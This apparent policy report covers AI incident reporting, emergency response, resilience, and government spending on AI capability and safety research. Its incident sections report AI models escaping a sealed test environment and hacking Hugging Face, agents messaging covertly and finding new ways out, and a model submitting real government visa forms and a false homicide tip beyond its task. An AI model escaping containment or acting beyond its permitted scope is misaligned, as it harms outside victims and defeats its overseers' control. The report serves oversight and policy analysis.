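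Enforcement is easiest during training, because few companies can afford a run above 10^26 operations and the large data centres it requires are hard to conceal. But like South Korea's threshold, this one will cover fewer capable models as training becomes more efficient. FRONTIER's July text allows the regulator to raise the threshold but not to lower it, so the regulator could exempt models that turned out to be harmless but could not add dangerous ones that needed less training. The EU avoids part of this problem because the Commission can also designate sufficiently capable models below its threshold.

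The fines may be too small to deter large companies. FRONTIER's maximum for defying an emergency order is $10 million a day, about 7% of daily revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. A company racing a competitor might pay that. Executives are likely to focus more on the criminal penalties and the risk of losing government contracts.

A pace limit would be the hardest rule for officials to check. A company could call a project ordinary engineering when AI agents were doing most of the research, and it could disagree in good faith with the regulator about what counts as meaningful human oversight. Government evaluators on site could count the chips the company assigned to automated research, but they would have more trouble measuring how quickly its models were improving, because difficult tests are scarce.

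## Emergency plans, incident reporting and resilience

Testing and review will not catch every dangerous model, so governments also have to plan for failures. Officials need to learn of a problem early enough to act on it, and the response needs a leader who has the authority to act and has practised doing so. Hospitals, banks and power companies need to be resilient enough to limit harm whatever its cause. In 2026 the US government worked hardest on early warning, after AI models escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' computers.

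### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, during internal hacking tests, two OpenAI models got out of a sealed-off environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other, which did much of the hacking, was a highly capable unreleased research model. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI explains that it had disabled some safeguards so that the tests would show the models' true abilities. The models attacked Hugging Face while trying to solve the test, though nobody had told them to.

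*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs who knew what from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. In May, AI agents began leaving one another messages on an internal system. On 4 July they overloaded it, causing an outage. OpenAI deleted the messages and repaired the system, but later that month agents found another way out. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because somebody had used them in an attack, which is how OpenAI learned that its own models were the attackers.

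So the victim knew about the attack before the company responsible did. OpenAI had publicly accepted responsibility by 22 July, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he saw "no malicious intent", according to Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*. A day later the FBI was declining to comment while others called for more transparency, as Combs (2026) reported in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*

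Other companies then disclosed similar cases. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety since the attack* (2026) lists break-ins by models from Anthropic, Meta and Google during security tests. Google's model had hacked three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it. A contractor, the start-up Irregular, had run the tests at both Google and Meta. If Google had noticed and reported its case in May, officials could have told Irregular's other clients to check their own test environments.

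OpenAI also found more incidents. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics website on 18 June, and complained that the company had taken too long to tell him. No personal data leaked. In September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment and disclosed six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). It also temporarily paused the training of its most advanced models and now plans to centralise its incident response. OpenAI made these changes voluntarily and can reverse them.

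### What companies must report, and how fast

The American government demanded reports in October, after a smaller incident. Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode.

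The Super Intelligence Force responded by telling AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and fix it immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies. According to Stan, the reporting system that Emil Michael is building for the Force should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards).

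No federal statute requires companies to file these reports. But Michael vowed in an interview to use export controls and other executive tools against companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Companies will probably take that threat seriously after what happened to Anthropic's models in June.

The day after the Force's first meeting, NIST, NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which defines more precisely what counts as an incident. It sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents, including notifying the government. A "control incident" is one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set. The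 definition applies even if nobody outside the company is affected. If an attacker tricks the agent into misbehaving, the agencies treat that as an instructed action, so it does not count.

Most usefully, the guidance also covers near-misses, events that could foreseeably have become control incidents. Under these definitions, the outage at OpenAI on 4 July would have been at least a near-miss and arguably a control incident, so the company would have had a reportable event before its models reached Hugging Face.

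Laws elsewhere set firmer deadlines but often cover fewer events.

| Rule | What a company reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force | Incidents involving its models | "Immediately", with no statute behind it |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
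| EU code of practice | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| China's cybersecurity rules | Serious network incidents | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other operators |

California's law would probably not have required a report of the Hugging Face break-in. Most of its incident categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, and the other covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The EU code is more relevant because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. But the EU's duties mostly apply to models on the market, and an unreleased model caused much of the damage in this case.

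Warnings can also come from the victims of an incident. Congress passed a law in 2022 that will require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, but the detailed rules were still pending in September 2026 (Poireault, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*, 2026). A reporting duty on frontier developers does little about agents built on open-weight models, whose developers may not know who is running them. Matias and Zhang argue for independent reporting on these agents in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026).

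Short reporting deadlines have a limited effect because they usually run from when an incident is discovered. In July an Anthropic model sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the department in early October. A 24-hour rule would have brought that notice forward by several days, but it would not have shortened the two months before Anthropic noticed. Better monitoring inside companies would have saved more time, which is why the agencies' guidance devotes two of its ten practices to monitoring.

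Companies also have a reason to keep their reports vague. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that engineers can learn from a candid report what failed, but a plaintiff or prosecutor can also learn what the company knew and when. Aviation has partly solved this problem. Since 1976 American pilots have sent reports of unintentional mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for those who report promptly. NASA can run the scheme because it does not punish pilots. Michael would receive AI companies' reports while threatening the companies with export controls, so he is likely to hear about incidents they expect to become public anyway and much less about near-misses.

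### Who would act in an emergency

RAND's Day After AGI exercises give some idea of how officials might respond. In the Two Moonshots scenario, which RAND ran six times, participants read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American AI company had passed a performance threshold it called AGI and wanted direct government support.

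Predd and colleagues report that participants often recommended more capital investment and looser energy regulation to speed up American companies. They also suggested giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. They disagreed about what else to do. Those who mainly feared falling behind China wanted to accelerate American work or slow down China's, while those who put more weight on threats to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

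The participants' advice depended on whether the first country to build AGI would keep its advantage, which they could not determine. Those who expected the advantage to last favoured aggressive action that would bypass the government's normal procedures. Participants also had no good way to judge whether China's 12-month timetable was realistic or whether the American company had really built AGI. They wanted the government to develop the ability to judge such claims, and to agree in advance on how it would work with the companies.

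Six runs of one scenario are weak evidence of how likely such a crisis is or which response would work. The advice also depends on the scenario. People who have just read about a $200 billion Chinese programme will think about a race, and they might recommend something quite different if the first report described an American model copying itself onto foreign computers. An exercise can still reveal a decision that nobody is equipped to make. One such finding is the inability to check a company's claim, which would matter in almost any scenario.

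A discussion also does not test how a response would work in practice. West and Gologorsky (2026) argue in *Train as you fight* that agencies need realistic, military-style exercises because checklists and response plans do not expose operational blind spots. For AI, an exercise could involve asking a cloud company at two in the morning to find and cut off every machine that a particular model is using. The agencies' October guidance recommends drills within companies, but including the government would also test whether federal officials know whom to call.

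No government appears to have published a contingency plan for loss of control of an AI system. Some may have secret plans, but hospitals and cloud companies can't rehearse plans they haven't seen. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results, and argues for comprehensive emergency protocols.

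China comes closest to having a general framework. Its national emergency plan, revised in 2025, mentions AI security, and its emergency system divides the work into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. Zhang and Kodama (2025), in *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, find that companies' own safety policies fit the prevention and monitoring phases. They recommend that Chinese regulators make such policies compulsory and require tests for catastrophic risks. The response phase, in which somebody has to stop the system, would still be much less developed.

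American plans for cyberattacks are more detailed, but they assume a human attacker. A 2016 presidential directive put the FBI in charge of pursuing the attacker and the Department of Homeland Security in charge of helping the victims. At Hugging Face, the attacker was a program whose owner, OpenAI, was willing to help, so there was nobody to pursue and the urgent task was to stop the program. OpenAI could do that on its own machines. If copies had been running on rented computers in several countries, officials would have needed to know who could order each cloud company to shut them down.

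NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) shows how early this work is. More than 400 people attended the workshop in May, and the agency's list of future work still includes updating its main guide to cyber incidents and clarifying what developers, deployers and users are each responsible for. Japan's AI Safety Institute has a framework that assumes incidents are inevitable and assesses whether an operator can see what an AI system is doing and contain it. Japan AISI warns that an operator who can't do both may have to suspend far more than the faulty part. A hospital, for example, could have to shut down its appointment system because of an error in its billing agent.

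*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, a 2025 paper, proposes a system for reporting and responding to AI incidents. Before releasing a frontier model, its developer would write a "national security case" explaining why the model is safe enough. Any event that weakened a claim in that case would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could then coordinate emergency containment and investigate the cause. This definition of an incident is clever because it would include evidence of danger before anyone was hurt. But it depends on the quality of the case, because an event would count only if it weakened a claim the developer had made.

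In *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, Wasinger and Yang (2026) doubt that the argument between safety and innovation will end, and think the Force should build a final line of defence in the meantime. Any such defence would still require decisions about who can declare an emergency and whom they can command.

### Limiting the damage

Section 2 of Trump's June 2026 order deals with resilience. It gave officials 30 days to start strengthening the cyber-defences of military, intelligence and civilian government systems. CISA had to issue binding directives to civilian agencies and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. It makes sense to help these organisations, because a small water company, for example, is unlikely to have staff who could use such a model without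 help.

The order also directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws with the NSA, CISA and willing companies. AI models can now find flaws faster than people can repair them, and several organisations may report the same one. The clearinghouse is meant to divide up the searching, confirm which flaws are real, decide which are most urgent and get the repairs to those who need them. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the order left several questions open, including who runs the clearinghouse day to day, who takes part and who is liable for mistakes. The order also provided no new money, so the White House budget office had to look for existing grant programmes with funds to spare.

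Encryption is harder to repair than most software. In 2022 the researchers Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a candidate for an American encryption standard. Breaking its weakest version took about an hour on a single processor core. SIKE's designers publicly acknowledged that it was insecure, and the damage was limited because it was still a candidate. AI models that are good at mathematics could make such discoveries more common.

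Replacing an encryption method already in use takes years. In August 2024, NIST published its first standards for encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, and its draft timetable allowed until 2035 to retire the older methods. It has since chosen a backup built on different mathematics, in case someone breaks the main method. Switching to the backup would protect only future messages, because a spy who had already copied files encrypted with the main method could read them once it was broken.

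Jackson makes the broadest case for resilience. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", which holds that some failures are inevitable in a system whose parts interact in complex ways and leave little slack, however good the safety devices are. AI agents add speed and unpredictability to systems that already fit this description. Jackson compares the task with civil defence and with preparations for terrorism after 2001, which involved households, companies and local authorities. He argues that a country that suffers smaller losses from AI accidents could end up ahead of one that built advanced AI first.

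The comparison also suggests that preparation has limits. Cold War civil defence could have saved many people at the edges of a nuclear attack, but no shelter programme could have made a full-scale war tolerable. Jackson's argument is convincing for the accidents it mostly addresses, which cost millions or billions of dollars but fall well short of a national catastrophe.

In a hypothetical case, an AI model finds a flaw in control software that 1,000 water companies use, and the manufacturer releases a repair ten days later. Every 30 days, half of the companies that still lack the repair install it, so 500 are still exposed on day 40 and 125 on day 100. Attackers can work out the flaw by studying the repair, which might take them only hours with AI's help. If the clearinghouse got the repair out in five days, the number of exposed companies would fall to 125 on day 95. If the companies instead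 installed it twice as fast, the number would fall to 125 on day 55. In this case, money for local engineers would do more good than money for finding flaws faster.

Water companies can also limit the harm while they wait, for example by disconnecting the software and working the pumps by hand. Resilience may well be enough in that case, since the damage is local and people can repair it, but it would not be enough against an engineered virus that spread easily. Governments and vaccine developers aim to produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat. If infections doubled every five days, 100 cases would become about 100 million in that time. Lockdowns would slow the spread but cause great hardship, and many people would still die before the vaccine arrived.

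Some software attacks could behave more like the virus. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that freely available AI models could power a worm (a program that copies itself between computers) that changes its strategy as it spreads. Matias and Zhang find this more worrying than the escape at OpenAI. The models run on ordinary computers, so no company could switch the worm off, and a repair that stopped it on one machine might not stop it on the next. Governments facing such threats have to rely much more on keeping dangerous capabilities out of attackers' hands.

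## What governments spend on building AI capability

Like the grants behind Trump's June order on cyber-defence, much of the money governments announce for building AI is not new. Ministers combine old budgets, company pledges and ten-year plans into one large total, and the amount a legislature has approved for the current year may be a small part of it.

### What counts as public money

Research grants are the simplest form of this spending. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of American university research, is seeking $655.2 million for AI in fiscal 2027 (October 2026 to September 2027), according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). Grant holders do not repay the money, and the public mostly gets published research in return.

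When a government builds a public computing centre, the state owns it. Britain spent about £225 million on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 AI chips, and officials can decide who uses it. Governments also buy AI from private companies. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, though it may end up buying much less.

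A government loan costs taxpayers less than the amount lent, because the government expects most of it to be repaid. In November 2025 the US Department of Energy lent $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, and Microsoft has agreed to buy the power. If the department expects to lose 5% of such a loan, the expected cost to taxpayers is about $50 million.

Tax relief rarely appears in an AI budget. Since July 2025, American companies have been able to deduct the full price of new equipment from their taxable profits in the first year. At the 21% corporate tax rate, a company that buys $10 billion of servers saves $2.1 billion at once. If it had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, it would save $420 million a year. The total is the same, but at 8% interest, having the money early is worth about $290 million. On $300 billion of equipment, the same relief would be worth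 about $8.7 billion, roughly twice what the federal government spends on AI research in a year. States add their own relief. Virginia's sales tax exemption for data centres cost $928 million in the 2023 financial year.

### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is the main American programme for using AI in science. Trump launched it in November 2025 and told the Department of Energy to connect the government's supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data in one platform. The aim is to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

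The announcements since then add up to almost $10 billion:

- $1.2 billion that the White House requested for a new AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027
- more than $5 billion from about 15 federal agencies
- $2.5 billion from industry
- a $1 billion partnership with Japan, which Smith (2026), in *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission*, dates to June

Little of this is new public money. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the $5 billion will come from NSF, NASA and other agencies. Federal research funding as a whole is set to fall in 2027. Almost all of industry's contribution is in kind. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that eleven companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500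 million from the chipmaker AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. A credit is worth its list price only to a laboratory that would otherwise have paid that price, and it may cost the donor much less. The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) nevertheless lists "billions in public-private partnerships" among the mission's achievements.

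The White House planned to fund the $1.2 billion request with unspent money from the 2021 infrastructure law. The Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026) also shows a $1.11 billion cut to the Department of Energy's Office of Science, which funds most of the department's basic research. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) describes the $1.2 billion as a reallocation from that office. By the committee's figures, the department's science offices together would gain $116 million, less than a tenth of the $1.2 billion.

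Both chambers of Congress rejected the request. The House bill leaves the new office unfunded but would raise the Office of Science's budget to $8.525 billion. The House Appropriations Committee says the bill still furthers the Genesis Mission. A Senate draft caps Genesis work across three offices at about $467.8 million. Until Congress agrees, the department is running on 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*).

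The mission does have some committed funding. In 2025, Congress provided $150 million to prepare scientific data for AI and $115 million for AI at the agency that looks after American nuclear weapons. The department ran a $293 million competition for research teams and announced the first 278 awards in the summer. In October it added $159 million in second-phase awards (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*). Darío Gil, who directs the mission, told Wilkinson that a lack of funding was limiting its impact. He has also disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

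### The rest of the American budget

The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) gives the most complete count of federal spending on AI research. It combines programmes devoted to AI with the AI share of other computing research.

| Fiscal year | AI programmes ($ million) | AI share of other programmes ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
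|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, actual | 2,237 | 1,674 | 3,911 |
| 2025, estimated | 2,357 | 1,834 | 4,191 |
| 2026, requested | 1,834 | 989 | 2,823 |

The $2.8 billion for 2026 is a third less than the estimate for 2025, though the council presents it as a strategic investment. Congress probably did not allow a cut that deep. For example, it gave NSF $8.75 billion for 2026, more than double what the White House had requested. The council published its count in May 2026, seven months into the fiscal year, but still used the requested figures, so its annual report does not show how much the government was spending on AI research that year.

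Even the final totals will depend on how much of each mixed programme agencies estimate to be AI. The National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research, account for more than half of the money in mixed programmes in the 2026 request. Little of this research has much to do with AGI. The Department of Agriculture alone asked for $92 million.

For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, about 240 times the $225.9 million the group had in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). But most of the money depended on a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that can pass the Senate with a simple majority, Breaking Defense (2026) reported.

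Not all of this sum is AI spending. A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop (2026) and other reporters that a nearly identical figure, $53.6 billion, would pay for autonomy, drone platforms and moving supplies under attack. Drone platforms include hardware such as motors and batteries, and the headline figure doesn't list software separately. The defence publication Janes lists AI and data infrastructure as a further item among the president's budget priorities. For comparison, the council's count for 2026 puts the Pentagon's AI research request at about $636 million.

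### Programmes elsewhere

Other governments' totals also need to be read with care. The European Union plans up to five "AI gigafactories", computing centres with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each, and has put a figure of €20 billion on them. Under rules that took effect in early 2026, the EU can pay up to 17% of the capital cost of the computing equipment, and the participating countries must at least match its share. For a gigafactory with €4 billion of equipment, that means up to €680 million from the EU and at least as much from national governments. If each contributed €680 million, private investors would have to provide the remaining €2.64 billion.

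China's funding totals are hard to interpret because they cover long periods. The state's third semiconductor fund has 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion) for a 15-year term, an average of about 23 billion yuan a year. A newer venture capital programme has a headline figure of 1 trillion yuan over 20 years, much of it expected to come from local governments and private investors. The national AI fund, set up in January 2025, is much smaller.

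South Korea publishes an annual AI budget, 9.9 trillion won for 2026, which is easier to compare with other countries' spending. Its separate 150 trillion won growth fund for strategic industries plans to put 30 trillion won into AI over five years, or 6 trillion a year, and about half of the fund's money is private. Adding the full 30 trillion won to the 2026 budget would therefore make the government's yearly AI funding look about three times as large as it is.

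| Programme | Amount | Period | Form | Progress so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission office (US) | $1.2 billion requested | Fiscal 2027 | Research and computing | None spent, as Congress rejected the request |
| Federal AI research (US) | $2.8 billion requested | Fiscal 2026 | Grants and government laboratories | Year over, but the May 2026 count gives no actual spending |
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (US) | $54.6 billion requested | Fiscal 2027 | Drones, software and logistics | $225.9 million in the 2026 budget |
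| AI gigafactories (EU) | €20 billion, mostly private | Several years | Part-payment for computing centres | No gigafactory in operation |
| AI action plan (UK) | About £2 billion | To 2030 | Public computing, and up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit | Early in a four-year spending period |
| National AI fund (China) | 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) | From 2025 | Investment in companies | Pays out as it invests |
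| AI budget (South Korea) | 9.9 trillion won ($7 billion) | 2026 | Chips, research and subsidies | Nearly complete, as it covers one year |
| IndiaAI Mission (India) | 104 billion rupees ($1.2 billion) | Five years from 2024 | Subsidised computing and grants | About a tenth budgeted in the first two years |

India's spending on AI has lagged far behind what it announced. Two years into its five-year AI mission, the government has used a tenth of the budget, so it is building capability more slowly than the total suggests. It budgeted 20 billion rupees for the mission in the 2025–26 financial year, then cut that to 8 billion during the year. The unspent money isn't necessarily lost, and renting chips as researchers need them may be wiser than buying them all at once.

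### Public and private money compared

In early 2026, company guidance and analysts' estimates put that year's capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft at about $650 billion, most of it for AI data centres. If Congress kept federal AI research in 2026 at the previous year's level of $4.2 billion, the ratio for the United States is

650 ÷ 4.2 ≈ 155

The four companies spent about $155 for every dollar of federal funding for AI research. The comparison is rough, because some of the companies' data centres are abroad and some of the money buys warehouses and ordinary office computing. If only three-quarters of the companies' spending was for AI, the figure falls to about $116. If Congress had accepted the White House's request for $2.8 billion, the original $155 would have been about $232.

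Adding the Pentagon's entire drone request makes the public side look as large as possible:

650 ÷ (4.2 + 54.6) ≈ 11

Even though that sum combines two fiscal years and counts all drone spending as AI spending, private spending is still 11 times as large. Including tax relief and government purchases would raise the public figure, and including the companies' own research salaries would raise the private one.

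Private commitments for later years are larger still. In a November 2026 securities filing, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That total covers many years, so comparing it with the $4.2 billion the federal government spends on AI research in one year would repeat the mistake that makes headlines about public funding misleading. Adding it to the $650 billion would count some spending twice, because Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and its payments will cover some of the same data centres that those companies are building.

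### Is it worth spending?

The case for public spending is strongest where a country depends on foreign suppliers. The June export controls on Anthropic's models, for example, cut off customers abroad, whose governments had no part in the decision. A ministry running an open-weight model on a publicly owned computer in its own country could have kept using it.

It would still have needed foreign chips. Europe's gigafactories will probably rely heavily on processors from Nvidia, an American company subject to the same export laws. Buying chips protects a country from a sudden loss of service, because delivered chips keep working, but the country could still be refused the next generation. Five gigafactories would not make Europe a rival to the American companies either, since their €20 billion, spread over several years, is less than 4% of what four companies planned to spend in 2026. A more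 modest and realistic aim would be to run existing models for hospitals, courts and armed forces, which the gigafactories could do.

Supporters also argue that public money pays for science that companies neglect. A company has little reason to clean up decades of fusion or climate data for everyone to use. Gil told Wilkinson that making existing datasets ready for AI would still take a huge effort. Well-organised data also stays useful much longer than a chip.

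This argument is much weaker if the money comes out of the science that AI is supposed to speed up. The 2027 request would have cut the Energy Department's biological and environmental research by 54% and provided nothing for a facility that measures clouds and the atmosphere. AI can find patterns in such measurements, but somebody has to keep taking them. At NSF, the share of proposals that win funding would fall from 18% to 7%, and researchers without grants might be unable to run their experiments even with excellent AI tools.

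University researchers also need public computers because few departments can afford the chips to study large models, and those that rely on a company's free credits may hesitate to criticise the company. The National AI Research Resource, an American pilot programme, has offered academics computing time since January 2024, but companies donate some of it. Public programmes don't always favour universities. Wilkinson found that more companies than universities, national laboratories or non-profit groups took part in the first 278 Genesis awards.

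Critics argue that public computers go out of date before researchers get much use from them. Political delays can make this worse. In 2023 the British government promised Edinburgh an £800 million supercomputer. The next government cancelled it in 2024 and revived it in 2025 with up to £750 million, while chips continued to improve.

Buying in stages reduces the problem. Suppose that a given sum buys 35% more computing power each year, so that after four years it buys 3.3 times as much. A government that spends a fifth of its budget each year will own about twice as much computing power by the fifth year as one that spends it all at once, though it will have less during the first three. Staged buying suits a university service with steady demand, but not a government that expects AGI within three years and wants computers for its own testers and scientists before then.

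Two other objections are that public spending is too small to matter next to private investment, and that it fuels a dangerous race towards AGI. These are hard to hold at the same time, because a research budget of $4.2 billion can hardly set the pace if companies spend more than 100 times as much. A public programme might still affect a race through how rivals interpret it. Officials have compared Genesis to the Manhattan Project and promised American dominance, and a Chinese planner may take those words more seriously than the budget. The drone request could provoke a response by its size alone, because $54.6 billion would buy a great many autonomous weapons even if little of it went to AI research.

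## What governments spend on safety research, and how much would be justified

Governments spend far less on making advanced AI safe than on making it more capable. The safety money mainly funds alignment research, which looks for ways to make AI systems do what people intend, and tests of whether models have dangerous abilities. Testing bodies usually publish a budget, but spending on alignment research is harder to count because most science agencies do not separate it from other computer science.

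### Testing budgets

Britain's AI Security Institute appears to have the largest budget of any public testing body, at £66 million a year (roughly $90 million). According to Osborne Clarke's *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem*, the government promised it £240 million as it leaves the science ministry to become an arm's-length body, which ministers do not run day to day. That would be £60 million a year over four years, slightly less than now, or £80 million a year over three. Canada gave its own institute C$50 million over five years.

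The American testing centre, which budget documents still call CAISI, has much less. For fiscal 2026, Congress told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, but only "up to" $10 million of its AI money on the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ. A loan from a federal technology fund added $10 million over two years, so IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the centre's 2026 budget at about $15 million.

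The White House wants to raise the centre's regular funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027 (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes by $115 million, and the House version would cut them slightly more. Neither is law, and the Senate's bill was still a draft on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026).

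Several proposals would authorise larger sums, but an authorisation only permits Congress to provide money later. In June the House Science Committee approved a bill authorising $20 million a year for the centre until 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, but withdrew it because nobody could yet say how much the centre needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Tech Jacks Solutions reports that a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act also includes $100 million a year, for three years.

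Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework in October under which NIST would set standards for frontier models and the government would test them continuously. The framework has no legislative text (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026), so it commits no money.

IFP estimated what the centre needs by listing the jobs that the AI Action Plan gives it, asking evaluation groups how many people each job would take, and adding the cost of computing, contracts and overheads. A limited centre that ran basic tests and wrote baseline standards would cost $26 million a year, close to the White House request. One that did everything in the plan would cost $84 million, about the price of one F-35 fighter jet. The White House prepared its request before Anthropic released Mythos Preview and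 OpenAI released GPT-5.5, models whose hacking abilities caught much of the government unprepared.

IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it gave its centre the same share of government spending as Britain does. That looks too high. Britain's government spends about £1.3 trillion a year and the American federal government about $7 trillion, so Britain's £66 million would scale up to roughly $350 million. That is still more than 20 times the American centre's present budget.

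### Grants for safety research

The Alignment Project, which the AI Security Institute leads, is one of the few public programmes devoted to alignment. It combines grants with computing time and advice from the institute's scientists. In February 2026 it made its first awards, to 60 projects in eight countries, and had £27 million available, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That averages at most about £450,000 a project.

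OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the £27 million. Other backers include Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, several philanthropies, and public bodies in Canada and Australia. British taxpayers therefore contribute less than the total. AI companies are also helping to fund research that might expose flaws in their own products, although a public institute runs the programme.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds risky research with a potentially large pay-off, has set aside a larger sum, £59 million, for a single programme called Safeguarded AI. Times Higher Education's *Reeves uplifts Aria budget to £1 billion and funds AI courses* puts the agency's total budget at £1 billion. Safeguarded AI aims to produce AI systems with mathematical guarantees. For a system that balances an electricity grid, engineers would write a formal model of the grid and a precise statement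 of what must never happen, such as overloading a line. The AI would then have to prove that its plan keeps the risk below an agreed limit, and a simpler program could check the proof.

A proof like this is only as reliable as the model of the grid. The method might work well for power lines, whose physics engineers understand, but specifying what must never happen is much harder when an AI system is advising a minister or running a company. The programme is a reasonable use of £59 million because success in even a few industries would be valuable, but it could easily produce nothing that works on a frontier model.

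Other public grants are smaller. The AI Security Institute launched a £5 million Challenge Fund in March 2025, and the British government gave an initial £8.22 million to a laboratory for AI security research, as Sims reported. In the United States, the National Science Foundation and private donors began a $20 million programme on safe machine learning in 2023. The UK government says that UK Research and Innovation, the main British science funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, but it doesn't state how much is for safety. Each 1% of that total spent on safety would average £4 million a year.

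### Public, philanthropic and company money

| Source | Amount | How certain it is |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (UK) | £66 million a year | Published budget |
| American testing centre | About $15 million in 2026 | Fairly certain, but includes part of a loan |
| Alignment Project | £27 million over several years | Total is published, public share is unclear |
| Safeguarded AI (UK) | £59 million over several years | Planned sum, and actual spending may differ |
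| Other science grants | Probably tens of millions of dollars a year | Very uncertain, as few agencies count safety separately |
| Philanthropy | Around $100 million in 2024 | Unofficial estimates, probably out of date |
| AI companies | Possibly billions of dollars a year | Little more than a guess |

The public programmes probably add up to about $200 million a year. Company spending could be much larger, but no leading company publishes a total. Much of the work is also hard to classify because it has commercial value too. For example, stopping a model from inventing facts makes it both safer and easier to sell.

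Computing power gives a rough idea of how much companies might spend on safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that gives an assumed 5% of its computing power to safety research, 50% to making models more capable and 45% to customers. At that share, a company with a $20 billion computing bill would spend $1 billion on safety, about five times the public total. Companies' promises are a poor guide to what they actually spend. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to controlling superintelligence, but it disbanded the team responsible less than a year later, and former staff told reporters that the team never received that much.

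### What a smaller risk is worth

Governments already put a price on small risks of death, for example when they decide whether to rebuild a dangerous road junction. American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, based largely on how much people will pay, or give up in wages, to be slightly safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies this figure to AI. If AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, removing that risk is worth

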